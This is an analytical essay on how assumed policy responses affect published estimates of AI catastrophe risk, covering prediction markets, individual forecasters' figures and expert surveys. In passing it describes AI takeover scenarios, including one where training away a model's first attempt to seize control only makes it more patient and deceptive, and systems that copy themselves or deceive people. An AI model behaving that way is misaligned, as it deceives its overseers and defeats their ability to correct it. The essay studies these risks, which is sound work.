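The same problem arises when people try to get policy advice from betting. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of 30%. In a conditional market, the organizer refunds every bet unless some condition holds. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions, an idea he calls "futarchy" when governments use it. His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* traces the proposal to a 1999 article. Nobody could collect a bet on human extinction, but traders could bet on a smaller AI disaster. If they held the beliefs in the two-danger example, the contract would trade at about 45 cents conditional on strong action and 19 cents conditional on inaction. A government that chose the policy with the lower price would choose inaction, which is more dangerous in that example.

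The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of markets on nuclear war, conditional on whether President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider both the danger of the no-fly zone itself and what the order would suggest about Trump's willingness to take other risks. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a closer parallel to AI policy. A government bailout may soften an economic crisis, but its approval also suggests that a crisis is coming, so a market may price the bailout as harmful.

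Letting the market make the decision does not necessarily help. Dynomight imagines two coins, of which the organizer will flip whichever has the higher-priced contract. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better bet for heads, yet traders should pay more for coin B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, coin A will be flipped instead, and they will get their money back. A user of the prediction site Manifold ran this market, and coin B's price rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The article also objects that the set-up is artificial, because real decision makers rarely know such exact odds or expect the truth to be revealed at a set time just before they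 choose.

Hanson accepts that the prices in such cases are biased, but attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing the time of the decision just beforehand, and treating "wait" as an option whenever the timing is uncertain. For AI policy, the first remedy would mean letting officials and company staff trade on confidential test results. *Decision Selection Bias*, from Hanson's blog, argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that even a market that fully controls the decision can produce the bias, because traders' shared beliefs about what approval would signal can affect whether the market approves a policy.

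Random decisions break the link between policy and danger, but bets may need to be restricted to those decisions. Suppose a coin toss replaces the governments' decision in 5% of futures in the two-danger example. The conditional probabilities barely change, from 44.7% to 43.6% for action and from 18.6% to 19.7% for inaction. If bets count only in the 5% of futures where the coin decides, fair prices are 26% for action and 42.5% for inaction, which are the intervention probabilities. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a more limited form of randomization, in which 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted are rejected at random. A commenter there asks whether the market would then have to be conditional on the decision being random. In the two-danger example it would, since an ordinary market conditional on inaction would still give only about 21%.

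*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) reports a theorem by Chen and colleagues that a decision market gives traders a strict incentive to report their true beliefs if and only if it chooses among the options at random and gives each one some chance. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), Wang and Pfeiffer show that the organizer can create this incentive by dividing each payout by the probability of choosing the option that was chosen, so a contract on an option with a 1% chance pays 100 times as much. Traders then expect to earn the same as they would if each option had its own prediction market, and have no reason to distort their forecasts in favor of the option more likely to be chosen.

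This result undercuts the claim in *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* that no payout rule can reward causal knowledge and also let people act on it. But the result does not cover traders who profit from the decision itself. In the essay's example, a contractor is bidding for government work, bets count only 1% of the time, and officials otherwise usually follow the prices. By the essay's calculation, the contractor could risk roughly 160 times the value of the contract on manipulating the market and still expect to break even. An AI company facing a costly treaty would have a similar motive to manipulate the market.

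Few governments would also let a lottery decide whether to sign a treaty. Without randomization, they are unlikely to get honest estimates for every option. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that when an expert's report determines the decision, the expert can be induced to report truthfully only the expected value of the recommended action. A government could therefore reward an adviser for accurately estimating the risk under the policy it adopts, but not under the policies it rejects.

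## What published individual estimates assumed

A few people who publish a p(doom) have said what response to AI risk they assumed, and some others have done so when questioned by critics. Toby Ord gave one of the clearest accounts in *The Precipice* (2020). He stated the baseline he used, the one he rejected, and roughly how far apart they were.

### Ord's Russian roulette

Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 6, and the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about 1 in 10, or about 60% of the total. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia.

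Ord observed that people often estimate future risks by assuming business as usual. He wrote that his own figures would have been "substantially higher" on that assumption, but misleading, because they would have overstated the actual chance of a catastrophe. He expects people to respond to growing risks with substantial efforts to reduce them, so he allowed for those efforts in his estimates.

This is a good reason to include the expected response when estimating how likely a catastrophe is, but it doesn't justify withholding the business-as-usual figure. The gap between the two figures shows how much Ord expects the response to reduce the risk. He gave a rough idea of the gap by comparing the century to a game of Russian roulette. He wrote that perhaps humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but will remove one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, that would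 lower the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6.

Ord's comparison doubles the total risk, but he did not say how much of the increase comes from AI. If the expected response reduces every risk in the same proportion, his business-as-usual figure for AI would be 20%. If it reduces only the AI risk, the figure would be about 27%, since the other risks would still contribute the same 1 in 15. If it reduces only the other risks, the AI figure would stay at 10%. Anyone who attributes the 20% figure to Ord is therefore adding an assumption he did not state.

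It is also unclear from the image how sure Ord is that the response will come. A forecaster could get 1 in 6 by being certain that humanity will remove exactly one bullet, or by giving a 50% chance to that outcome, a 25% chance to both bullets staying in, and a 25% chance to both coming out. Ord's remark that there "might just be time" to remove the last bullet suggests his view is closer to the second.

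Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. Even the highest business-as-usual figure above falls inside that range. The choice of baseline still matters, because the range reflects Ord's doubts about his own judgment, which could be wrong in either direction, while moving to business as usual can only raise the figure, assuming the expected response reduces risk.

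The meaning of "unaligned AI" is less clear than the baseline. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several dangers that the 1 in 10 might or might not include. An AI system might seize power for its own ends, make a catastrophic mistake while trying to follow instructions, or faithfully serve a malicious operator. The ambiguity also makes it harder to choose a response, because laws and policing might do more against malicious operators, and technical research might do more against systems that seize power.

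### Estimates with and without effort

Some forecasters have estimated the risk from AI under more than one baseline. In an online discussion, one commenter expected doom to prevail if people made only small efforts to avoid it, but thought the actual efforts would be substantial and would lower the risk to about 20–30%. If "prevail" means more than 50%, the commenter expected those efforts to remove at least two-fifths of the risk.

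The commenter explained how someone could put the probability of doom as low as 10–20% while thinking AI is dangerous by default, if they also thought people would probably act. The reasons for expecting this included that an alarming accident could help countries coordinate and that AI itself could do much of the safety research. The commenter was replying to someone who could not see how a well-informed person could go that low, and who took such a figure to suggest a belief that AI would turn out fine by default.

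The questioner's estimate also included a possible policy response. About two-thirds of their hope rested on people agreeing not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for several years, which they thought about 20% likely. The dispute about p(doom) was therefore at least partly about politics.

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for more advanced systems that those AIs go on to build. When a reader asked whether the figures allowed for efforts at prevention, Christiano answered that they were all-things-considered estimates and accounted for people doing their best to prevent the danger.

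He then estimated the risk without those efforts, at first putting it at perhaps 50%, compared with 22% with realistic efforts. He soon revised this, applying the 50% only to systems that humans build, for which his ordinary estimate was 15%. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover quite likely, at maybe 80–90%. His estimate without effort therefore depends mainly on how long the lack of effort lasts.

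Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. He said it is hard to separate government policy from companies' voluntary measures, and he thought firms might solve the problem simply because they wanted to make a good product. This makes his no-effort figure hard to interpret, but it affects the 22% less, because that estimate requires only a forecast of what people will do.

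Another reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher (someone who tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) quit the next day and nobody replaced them. Christiano replied that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way. This suggests that his estimate if those researchers quit would be close to 22%, well below the 50% for no effort by anyone, though he did not give a number.

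A participant in the same exchange put the risk at over 95% if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano took this as an alternative to his own estimate of 50%. The participant then explained that the condition was meant to cover any measures that turned out to be insufficient, given how dangerous AI really is. The figure has to be high under that definition, because insufficient measures will usually be followed by a catastrophe. Someone could accept the 95% and still have a p(doom) of about 20% if they thought the measures had an 80% chance of being sufficient. To be useful, a policy baseline has to describe what people do without assuming whether it works.

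### Three wordings of Shah's 90%

Rohin Shah's 2019 estimate shows how easily a baseline can change between a conversation and a headline. Shah was then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Researchers from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked him how likely he thought it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He said about 90%.

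*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reported Shah's estimate as a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". The summary at the top of the transcript, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (AI Impacts, 2019), is much narrower, because it concerns only intervention by "current longtermists", meaning here people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future and work on reducing AI risk.

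| Wording | Who adds nothing more | What the 90% rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's question | "Us", through safety research or similar work | Things not going well |
| Bergal's article | Not stated | AI systems being unsafe |
| Transcript summary | Current longtermists | Human extinction caused by AI working against humans |

Read literally, Bergal's wording is close to an assumption that nobody intervenes. The estimate in the summary assumes that one fairly small group makes no further effort. Forecaster A gave 40% for the first baseline and 26.5% for the second, so the difference in wording can matter a great deal.

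Shah's reasons fit only the narrower reading. His main argument was that AI will develop gradually and will fail in smaller ways before any failure could cause extinction. He expected AI researchers to learn from those failures and fix their causes. As evidence, he pointed to the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems were treating people unfairly. He also thought that the organizations building AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. Both reasons depend on people intervening, so a forecaster who assumed that nobody would intervene could not use them to support the 90%.

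This part of Shah's forecast is directly challenged by Cotra's scenario, in which a company trains away its model's first attempt to seize control and only makes the model more patient. The interviewers raised a similar worry, that developers would patch over the problem and release a more deceptive system. Shah replied that he would be surprised if nobody had noticed such deception in earlier, less dangerous cases. This disagreement is about how well ordinary developers respond to accidents, so it would remain even if everyone agreed to leave longtermists out of the estimate.

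In the comments on the interview, a reader who had been collecting AI risk estimates complained that they were hard to compare because everyone seemed to include different things in "risk". The reader listed the three wordings and noted that applying the same 90% to all of them oddly rules out some bad outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of extinction through AI working against humans, and also a 10% chance of any bad outcome, then there is no chance of a different bad outcome, such as AI corrupting human values but leaving people alive.

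Shah chose the summary's wording as the best of the three. He also said he had been thinking only about AI systems that work against humans, and had asked for a note saying so in the transcript. He explained that when he hears a question about the risk without additional safety research, he tends to think of the dangers he expects safety research to address. He was more hopeful that society would deal with the wider dangers through coordination. The words "by us doing safety research" therefore excluded one group's effort from the baseline and also led Shah to leave out the risks that this group was not working on.

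He warned readers not to take the number too seriously, since at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%. The summary adds that he made the guess before taking other researchers' opinions into account, so his all-things-considered view could have been different. If he thought longtermists' work would reduce the risk at all, his unconditional estimate for the same kind of extinction should have been below 10%.

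Another commenter objected to calling the 90% "unusually large". The article had given no evidence of what other safety researchers believed, and the commenter pointed out that a 10% risk of catastrophe is high enough to make someone enter the field. A third replied that, judging from private conversations, most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area were more pessimistic. But this comparison shows that Shah was an optimist only if the other researchers also left out the work of the group his estimate excluded.

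Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026, he still rejected the view that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. He said no argument had convinced him to expect this "by default", but he thought the danger was plausible enough to justify a lot of work.

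The word "default" has become harder to interpret since 2019, because Shah's own team is now part of a leading AI company. He describes company safety teams as "probably the biggest force" on the technical side of AI safety. Including these teams in the default makes it quite different from a default without them, and many of their members might well have counted as "us" in 2019. Shah also thinks that if AI begins to speed up AI research, safety research will largely keep pace but governance will not. This policy forecast is less hopeful than his earlier remarks about coordination, so an estimate covering all AI dangers might have changed even if his view of misaligned AI had not.

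### What Aird's database could sort

Anyone who collects estimates has to decide which baseline each one assumes. In his public database of existential risk estimates, which he last updated in May 2023, Aird put unconditional estimates on the main sheet and conditional ones on another.

One reader asked whether the probabilities assumed that people would take all possible preventive measures, which would make every entry a best-response estimate that nothing could lower. Aird replied that the entries on the main sheet were people's estimates of what would actually happen, "unless I made mistakes". The risk would presumably be lower if people put in more effort than the estimators expected. He quoted Ord's explanation of his baseline as helpful context.

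Aird also warns in the database that it is often hard to know exactly what someone was estimating or "what other conditions are perhaps being assumed". He says he may have misread some estimates and asks readers to point out errors. The two sheets separate estimates that mention a condition from those that do not, which is as much as anyone could do without asking each forecaster. A forecaster who assumed business as usual without saying so would probably have ended up on the main sheet beside Ord, because the estimate would have looked unconditional.

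Aird also warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had talked to each other and seen each other's numbers. If one of them adjusted toward a colleague's figure without knowing the policy assumptions behind it, the new estimate would mix two sets of assumptions, and the estimator could not fully identify them.

### A ban on AI research as a term in the calculation

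Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take a more explicit approach. They calculate p(doom) by asking how humanity might survive, and one of their four answers is a policy:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
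- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The three philosophers treat these as layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Each probability is conditional on the failure of the layers before it:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | neither plateau, and alignment fails)

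They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins in turn, where everyone survives if any coin lands heads. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%, the chance of getting four tails in a row.

The formula includes the chance of a ban as a separate term, so we can see how much of each result depends on it. The first three columns of the table come from the paper, which uses five invented forecasters to show how widely the answers vary. The last column shows each result with the chance of a ban set to zero and the other numbers unchanged.

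| Invented forecaster | Chance of a ban | P(doom) | P(doom) with no chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The strong optimist, the moderate optimist and the pessimist each give every layer the same chance. The alignment fan gives the technical plateau 10%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The cultural plateau fan gives those layers 5%, 20% and 10% respectively, and so has a high p(doom) despite thinking a ban fairly likely. If this forecaster thought a ban had no chance, their estimate would rise by more than 20 points, even if their view of the technology stayed the same.

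The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, and reports the resulting p(doom) as roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. If the two plateaus, one technical and one imposed by a ban, together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, powerful AI arrives with a probability of at least 20%. Keeping the total risk under 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work. The 80% limit is generous to optimists about politics, because someone who gives a technical plateau a 30% chance can reach it only if a ban succeeds in about 71% of the remaining cases.

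They see several obstacles to such a ban. Countries would have to agree that AI threatens everyone's survival, and companies and governments would still have strong reasons to keep building it. Each would also fear that rivals would continue if it stopped. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, the period the paper considers, and it might have to cover all machine learning if no narrower ban could be enforced. A forecaster concerned with the next ten years could reasonably give a temporary ban a much higher chance.

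The ban is the only policy the formula makes explicit, but the chances of alignment and oversight also depend on how much people invest in them. The paper argues that spending on tools for detecting misaligned AI could significantly raise the chance of survival. A forecaster who gives oversight a 40% chance has therefore already assumed some level of spending.

The layers can also interfere with each other. In one scenario from the paper, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further development, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. Suppose the moderate optimist expects new safety technology to raise the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 60%, but also to lower the chance of a ban from 50% to 35% by preventing accidents that would have led to one. P(doom) then rises from 6.25% to 6.5%. A forecaster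 therefore cannot always change the assumed effort in one layer and leave the others fixed. The three philosophers do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing a particular accident avoids the harm it would have done and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

In a footnote, they suggest that the probability of doom conditional on a safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions than the unconditional probability, which has the drawback of "building in assumptions about which of those choices we are likely to take".

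Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, gives a simpler example of an estimate that shows the policy response it relies on. His p(doom) is 40%, and a note beside his entry in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* explains that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Most of his hope therefore depends on a policy. If a pause accounts for 50 of those 60 points, his estimate should rise to 80% (40 of the remaining 50 points) once he learns that there will be no pause.

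### Amodei, Hinton and Bengio

No other entry on PauseAI's list, including the one for deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, mentions a policy. The list includes a caution that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, but it does not mention differences in policy assumptions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was asked for his p(doom) at a public event in September 2025. He said that he hated the term, and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The article mentions no assumption about policy. The outcomes are also loosely defined, since the two figures add up to 100% and leave no room for anything in between.

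Amodei's later statements show that he thinks the response to AI risk matters, but they do not settle what response he assumed in his 25% estimate. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and said he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. In September, he told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down."

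Everything he said on stage is consistent with the 25% either allowing for a possible slowdown or assuming there won't be one. Suppose he thinks a slowdown has an even chance of happening and would halve the risk. If the 25% allows for that possibility, his estimate of the risk is about 33% without a slowdown and 17% with one. If the 25% assumes no slowdown, his unconditional estimate is about 19%.

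The chance of a slowdown may also have changed since he gave the figure. The programmer Armin Ronacher notes in *P(doom)* (2026) that after Amodei published a post on pacing frontier development, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted to do the same. If these statements make a slowdown more likely, an expected-response estimate from 2025 is out of date and should probably be lower, unless the companies' alarm is itself a sign of greater danger. An estimate that assumed no slowdown would not need this correction.

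In a September 2026 interview with the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of human extinction not unreasonable. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he added that countries will eventually cooperate because they share an interest in preventing AI from replacing people, but he was unsure whether they would do so in time. Hinton did not say whether the 10% took account of this policy forecast.

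He also said that he once thought such a disaster would become possible in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps 10 or less. A shorter period leaves governments less time to cooperate, so an estimate that included the expected response should have risen, other things being equal. But Hinton was already giving a figure of about 10% in 2023. He has given higher figures in between, and PauseAI's list quotes him as saying "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, so his figures show no clear trend.

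In October 2026, Hinton put the chance of extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, in a *Guardian* interview reported by 凤凰网 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science. Hinton replied that he wanted to convey a real chance of something extremely serious happening, not to make a prediction. He compared it to a car that nobody would get into after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

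The comparison fits a conditional estimate better than an unconditional one. The 10% is the risk to someone who gets in. If nine out of ten people who hear the warning refuse to get in, the chance that a given person ends up in a rollover is only 1%, but anyone deciding whether to get in still needs the 10%. An estimate of the risk if AI development goes ahead without a stronger response would therefore suit Hinton's purpose best, but he has not said that his figure assumes this.

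## What surveys asked and how much the baseline changed the answers

Survey researchers usually publish their questions, so readers can check which policy, if any, respondents had to assume. Most of the best-known questions about AI catastrophe don't specify a policy. The main exception is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which the same experts estimated each risk under two policy scenarios. It gives the most direct evidence of how much the baseline affects experts' estimates, although the catastrophes it covers can be far smaller than extinction.

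### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

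For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that AI might cause by late 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional AI-specific mitigations, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The published figures are averages across experts.

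Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Approximate share of the risk removed |
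|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

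For these five risks, the estimates were about two-fifths to three-fifths lower in the scenario with mitigations. The same people answered for both scenarios, so differences between groups of experts cannot explain the drop. But people who estimate a risk first without mitigations and then with them have an obvious reason to lower the second number, so two separate groups, each shown one scenario, might have differed by less.

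The drop for dangerous capabilities, 9.5 points, equals the width of the 95% confidence interval around the business-as-usual figure (16.9% to 26.4%). Not knowing which scenario a figure came from would therefore add about as much uncertainty as the choice of experts.

The largest percentage-point drops were mostly in the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or high figures may have more room to fall. The second reason would make the scenarios harder to distinguish, since work already under way belongs in business as usual.

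Two of the 24 risks, governance failure and competitive dynamics, are partly about policy. Governance failure means rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI, so an expert who assumes that governments make sensible efforts has already assumed away some of it. The same is true of competitive dynamics, because an effort to address AI risk could include an agreement to slow the race. This may help explain why competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion in the table.

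### A threshold far below extinction

A harm counts as catastrophic in this study if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage in another area, for example by creating a total surveillance state. A million people are about 0.012% of humanity, and $100 billion in losses can build up without anyone dying. One expert complained that, on this scale, a year of unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even if the world was on its way to a flourishing future.

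Someone could therefore give 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and less than 1% for human extinction without contradicting themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that participants in forecasting tournaments gave 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 with a threshold of 800 million deaths. They add that specialists in AI risk may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

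We also cannot add up the 24 figures to get a total risk, because one event could belong to several categories. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

The proportional drop does not carry over to p(doom) either. Better software security might prevent a $100 billion cyberattack but do little to stop an AI system from taking over. If so, pragmatic mitigations would remove a smaller share of the extinction risk than of the risks in the table. The share could also be larger, since companies and governments might concentrate on the worst outcomes and leave smaller ones to insurers.

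### Weighting the two scenarios

The experts did not say how likely they thought each scenario was, so the study yields no expected-response estimate. Readers can calculate one by assuming a probability *w* for pragmatic mitigations. If business as usual is the only alternative, the risk from dangerous capabilities is (21.5 − 9.5*w*)%. This is about 19.6% if mitigations have a 20% chance, 16.8% if they have a 50% chance, and 13.9% if they have an 80% chance.

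The weight given to each scenario can also determine whether a risk passes the 10% mark that the study uses in its headline results. Competitive dynamics is above 10% under business as usual and below it with mitigations, and its weighted average drops below 10% once the chance of mitigations exceeds about 69%. Twelve other risks also fall from above 10% to below it with mitigations. The number of risks above 10% could therefore be anywhere from five to 18, depending on how likely mitigations are, a political forecast that nobody in the study made.

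Governments might do something that neither of the study's scenarios covers. They might agree to slow AI development, which goes well beyond cost-effective mitigation, or they might repeal existing safeguards. Suppose a forecaster gives a slowdown a 20% chance, puts the risk from dangerous capabilities at 4% if it happens, and splits the remaining 80% equally between the study's two scenarios. The average risk is then 0.4 × 21.5% + 0.4 × 12% + 0.2 × 4%, or 14.2%, compared with 16.8% for an equal split without the slowdown. A forecaster who expected repeals would add a scenario with a risk above 21.5%.

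These averages also treat the experts' answers as conditional probabilities. If the experts instead imagined someone imposing the mitigations, the 12% leaves out the evidence that a decision to impose them would give about the danger.

### What the experts counted as pragmatic

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short. They thought a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, would fix respondents' attention on a number whose practical meaning even experts would not know. A detailed list of policies would have built in assumptions that experts could reasonably dispute. Six people who tested the questionnaire took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic, near-term measures.

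In their written comments, the experts interpreted "pragmatic mitigations" in widely different ways. For dangerous capabilities, one expert included government control of computing power and compulsory tests before release. For misalignment, another expected much of the benefit to come from slower AI progress and from rules forcing companies to adopt basic security. For toxic content, a third had in mind stronger filters, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. Many people would call some of the first two experts' measures strong regulation.

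On power centralization, by contrast, one expert doubted that "small scale pragmatic tinkering" would help and thought the problem needed regulation on an unprecedented scale. Another wrote that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition". Both took "pragmatic" to exclude the policies most likely to reduce this risk, so the remaining 11% may partly reflect how experts read the word, as well as how hard it is to limit the power of large AI companies.

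Experts could read each other's comments between rounds, which may have brought their assumptions closer together. But they did not have to agree on a list of measures, so the averages combine estimates based on whatever measures each expert had in mind.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In October 2023, they asked 1,321 of these researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

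The question has no policy condition and no deadline. Read literally, it asks for an unconditional probability, but the answers don't show whether respondents gave one. Forecaster A from the earlier example would answer 23% on this reading, but might answer 40% after picturing a future without any change in policy. In the survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but that is a preference, and the estimate should reflect only what they expected to happen.

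Some of the survey's other questions did restrict what people might do. When the researchers estimated how soon "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, they had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. It is unclear whether a treaty to halt AI research would count as a negative disruption, since its supporters would consider it positive. The 5% estimate did not assume undisturbed science, so combining it with the 2047 date mixes forecasts made under different assumptions.

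A similar question, about when machines could do every human job, left out that assumption and got a date of 2116, almost 70 years later. Grace and colleagues mention the missing assumption as a possible cause of the gap but say they don't know the real reason. The assumption probably doesn't explain much of it, because respondents would have had to expect disruptions long or likely enough to delay AI by decades. The second question also differed in other ways, such as first asking about particular occupations.

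Other comparisons within the survey show that wording can matter as much as policy. The researchers asked different random groups three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. One version covered only cases in which humans are unable to control advanced AI. The general question includes those cases, so the answers to the narrower version should have been no higher. Yet 51% of respondents to the narrower version gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general question and 41% for a third version. Grey and Segerie give a mean of 14.4% for extinction risk within 100 years.

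The survey also asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. As in the treaty example, this assumption should normally raise the estimated risk. But the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the question that made no such assumption. Dividing 100% among several outcomes probably leads people to give less to each than they would if asked about it alone, and this effect seems to have outweighed that of the assumption.

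Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason that the 5% is. The mean probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in the 2022 survey to 9% in the 2023 survey. Between the surveys, ChatGPT appeared, two open letters warned of AI's dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation. Respondents may have lowered their estimates because they expected a stronger response, or because the new systems seemed less threatening than they had feared. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, though researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

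*FAQ* (Grace, 2025), published on the AI Impacts blog on October 31, 2025, mentions a 2024 round of the survey with "results coming soon". The 2023 round was then still the latest with published results, so any policy forecast included in the 5% predates the New York and Illinois laws and the latest calls for a slowdown.

### The "largely unimpeded" condition at Harvard

One later survey added a policy condition to the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of people who attended a talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments.

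They asked for the same probability of extinction or disempowerment, but added in parentheses, "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer beforehand was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The researchers in 2023 had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

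It is tempting to read the gap as the effect of taking away the government response. The two surveys differed in several other ways, however:

- **Respondents:** the 2023 survey went to published AI researchers, while the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title. Only 10 of the 89 described their knowledge of the subject as expert.
- **Participation:** about 180 people attended, so the 89 were roughly half of the audience.
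- **Date:** more than two years passed between the surveys, and AI systems became much more capable in that time.
- **Format:** the researchers typed in any number they liked, while the audience chose from seven ranges, and the analysis used the midpoint of each range.

Kestin and Soares mention all of these differences and suggest only that the added condition may have pushed the estimates up.

The condition is very unlikely to account for the whole gap. Suppose one forecaster gives 50.5% if companies proceed unimpeded and 16.2% overall. If outside intervention removed all of the risk, the forecaster would have to think intervention at least 68% likely. If it removed only half of the risk, the overall figure would still be 25% even if intervention were certain. In the Delphi study, pragmatic mitigations removed 58% of the risk from competitive dynamics, the largest share in the table. A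 reduction of that size would still leave 21%. To get from 50.5% to 16.2% through policy alone, the forecaster would need to be confident of much stronger intervention than the Delphi experts seem to have imagined.

A cleaner test would have given the condition to a random half of the audience, much as Grace and colleagues gave different wordings to random groups of researchers. Without such a test, the Harvard figures could reflect a large effect, a small one or none. Respondents who already assumed governments would do little would have given the same answer with or without the condition.

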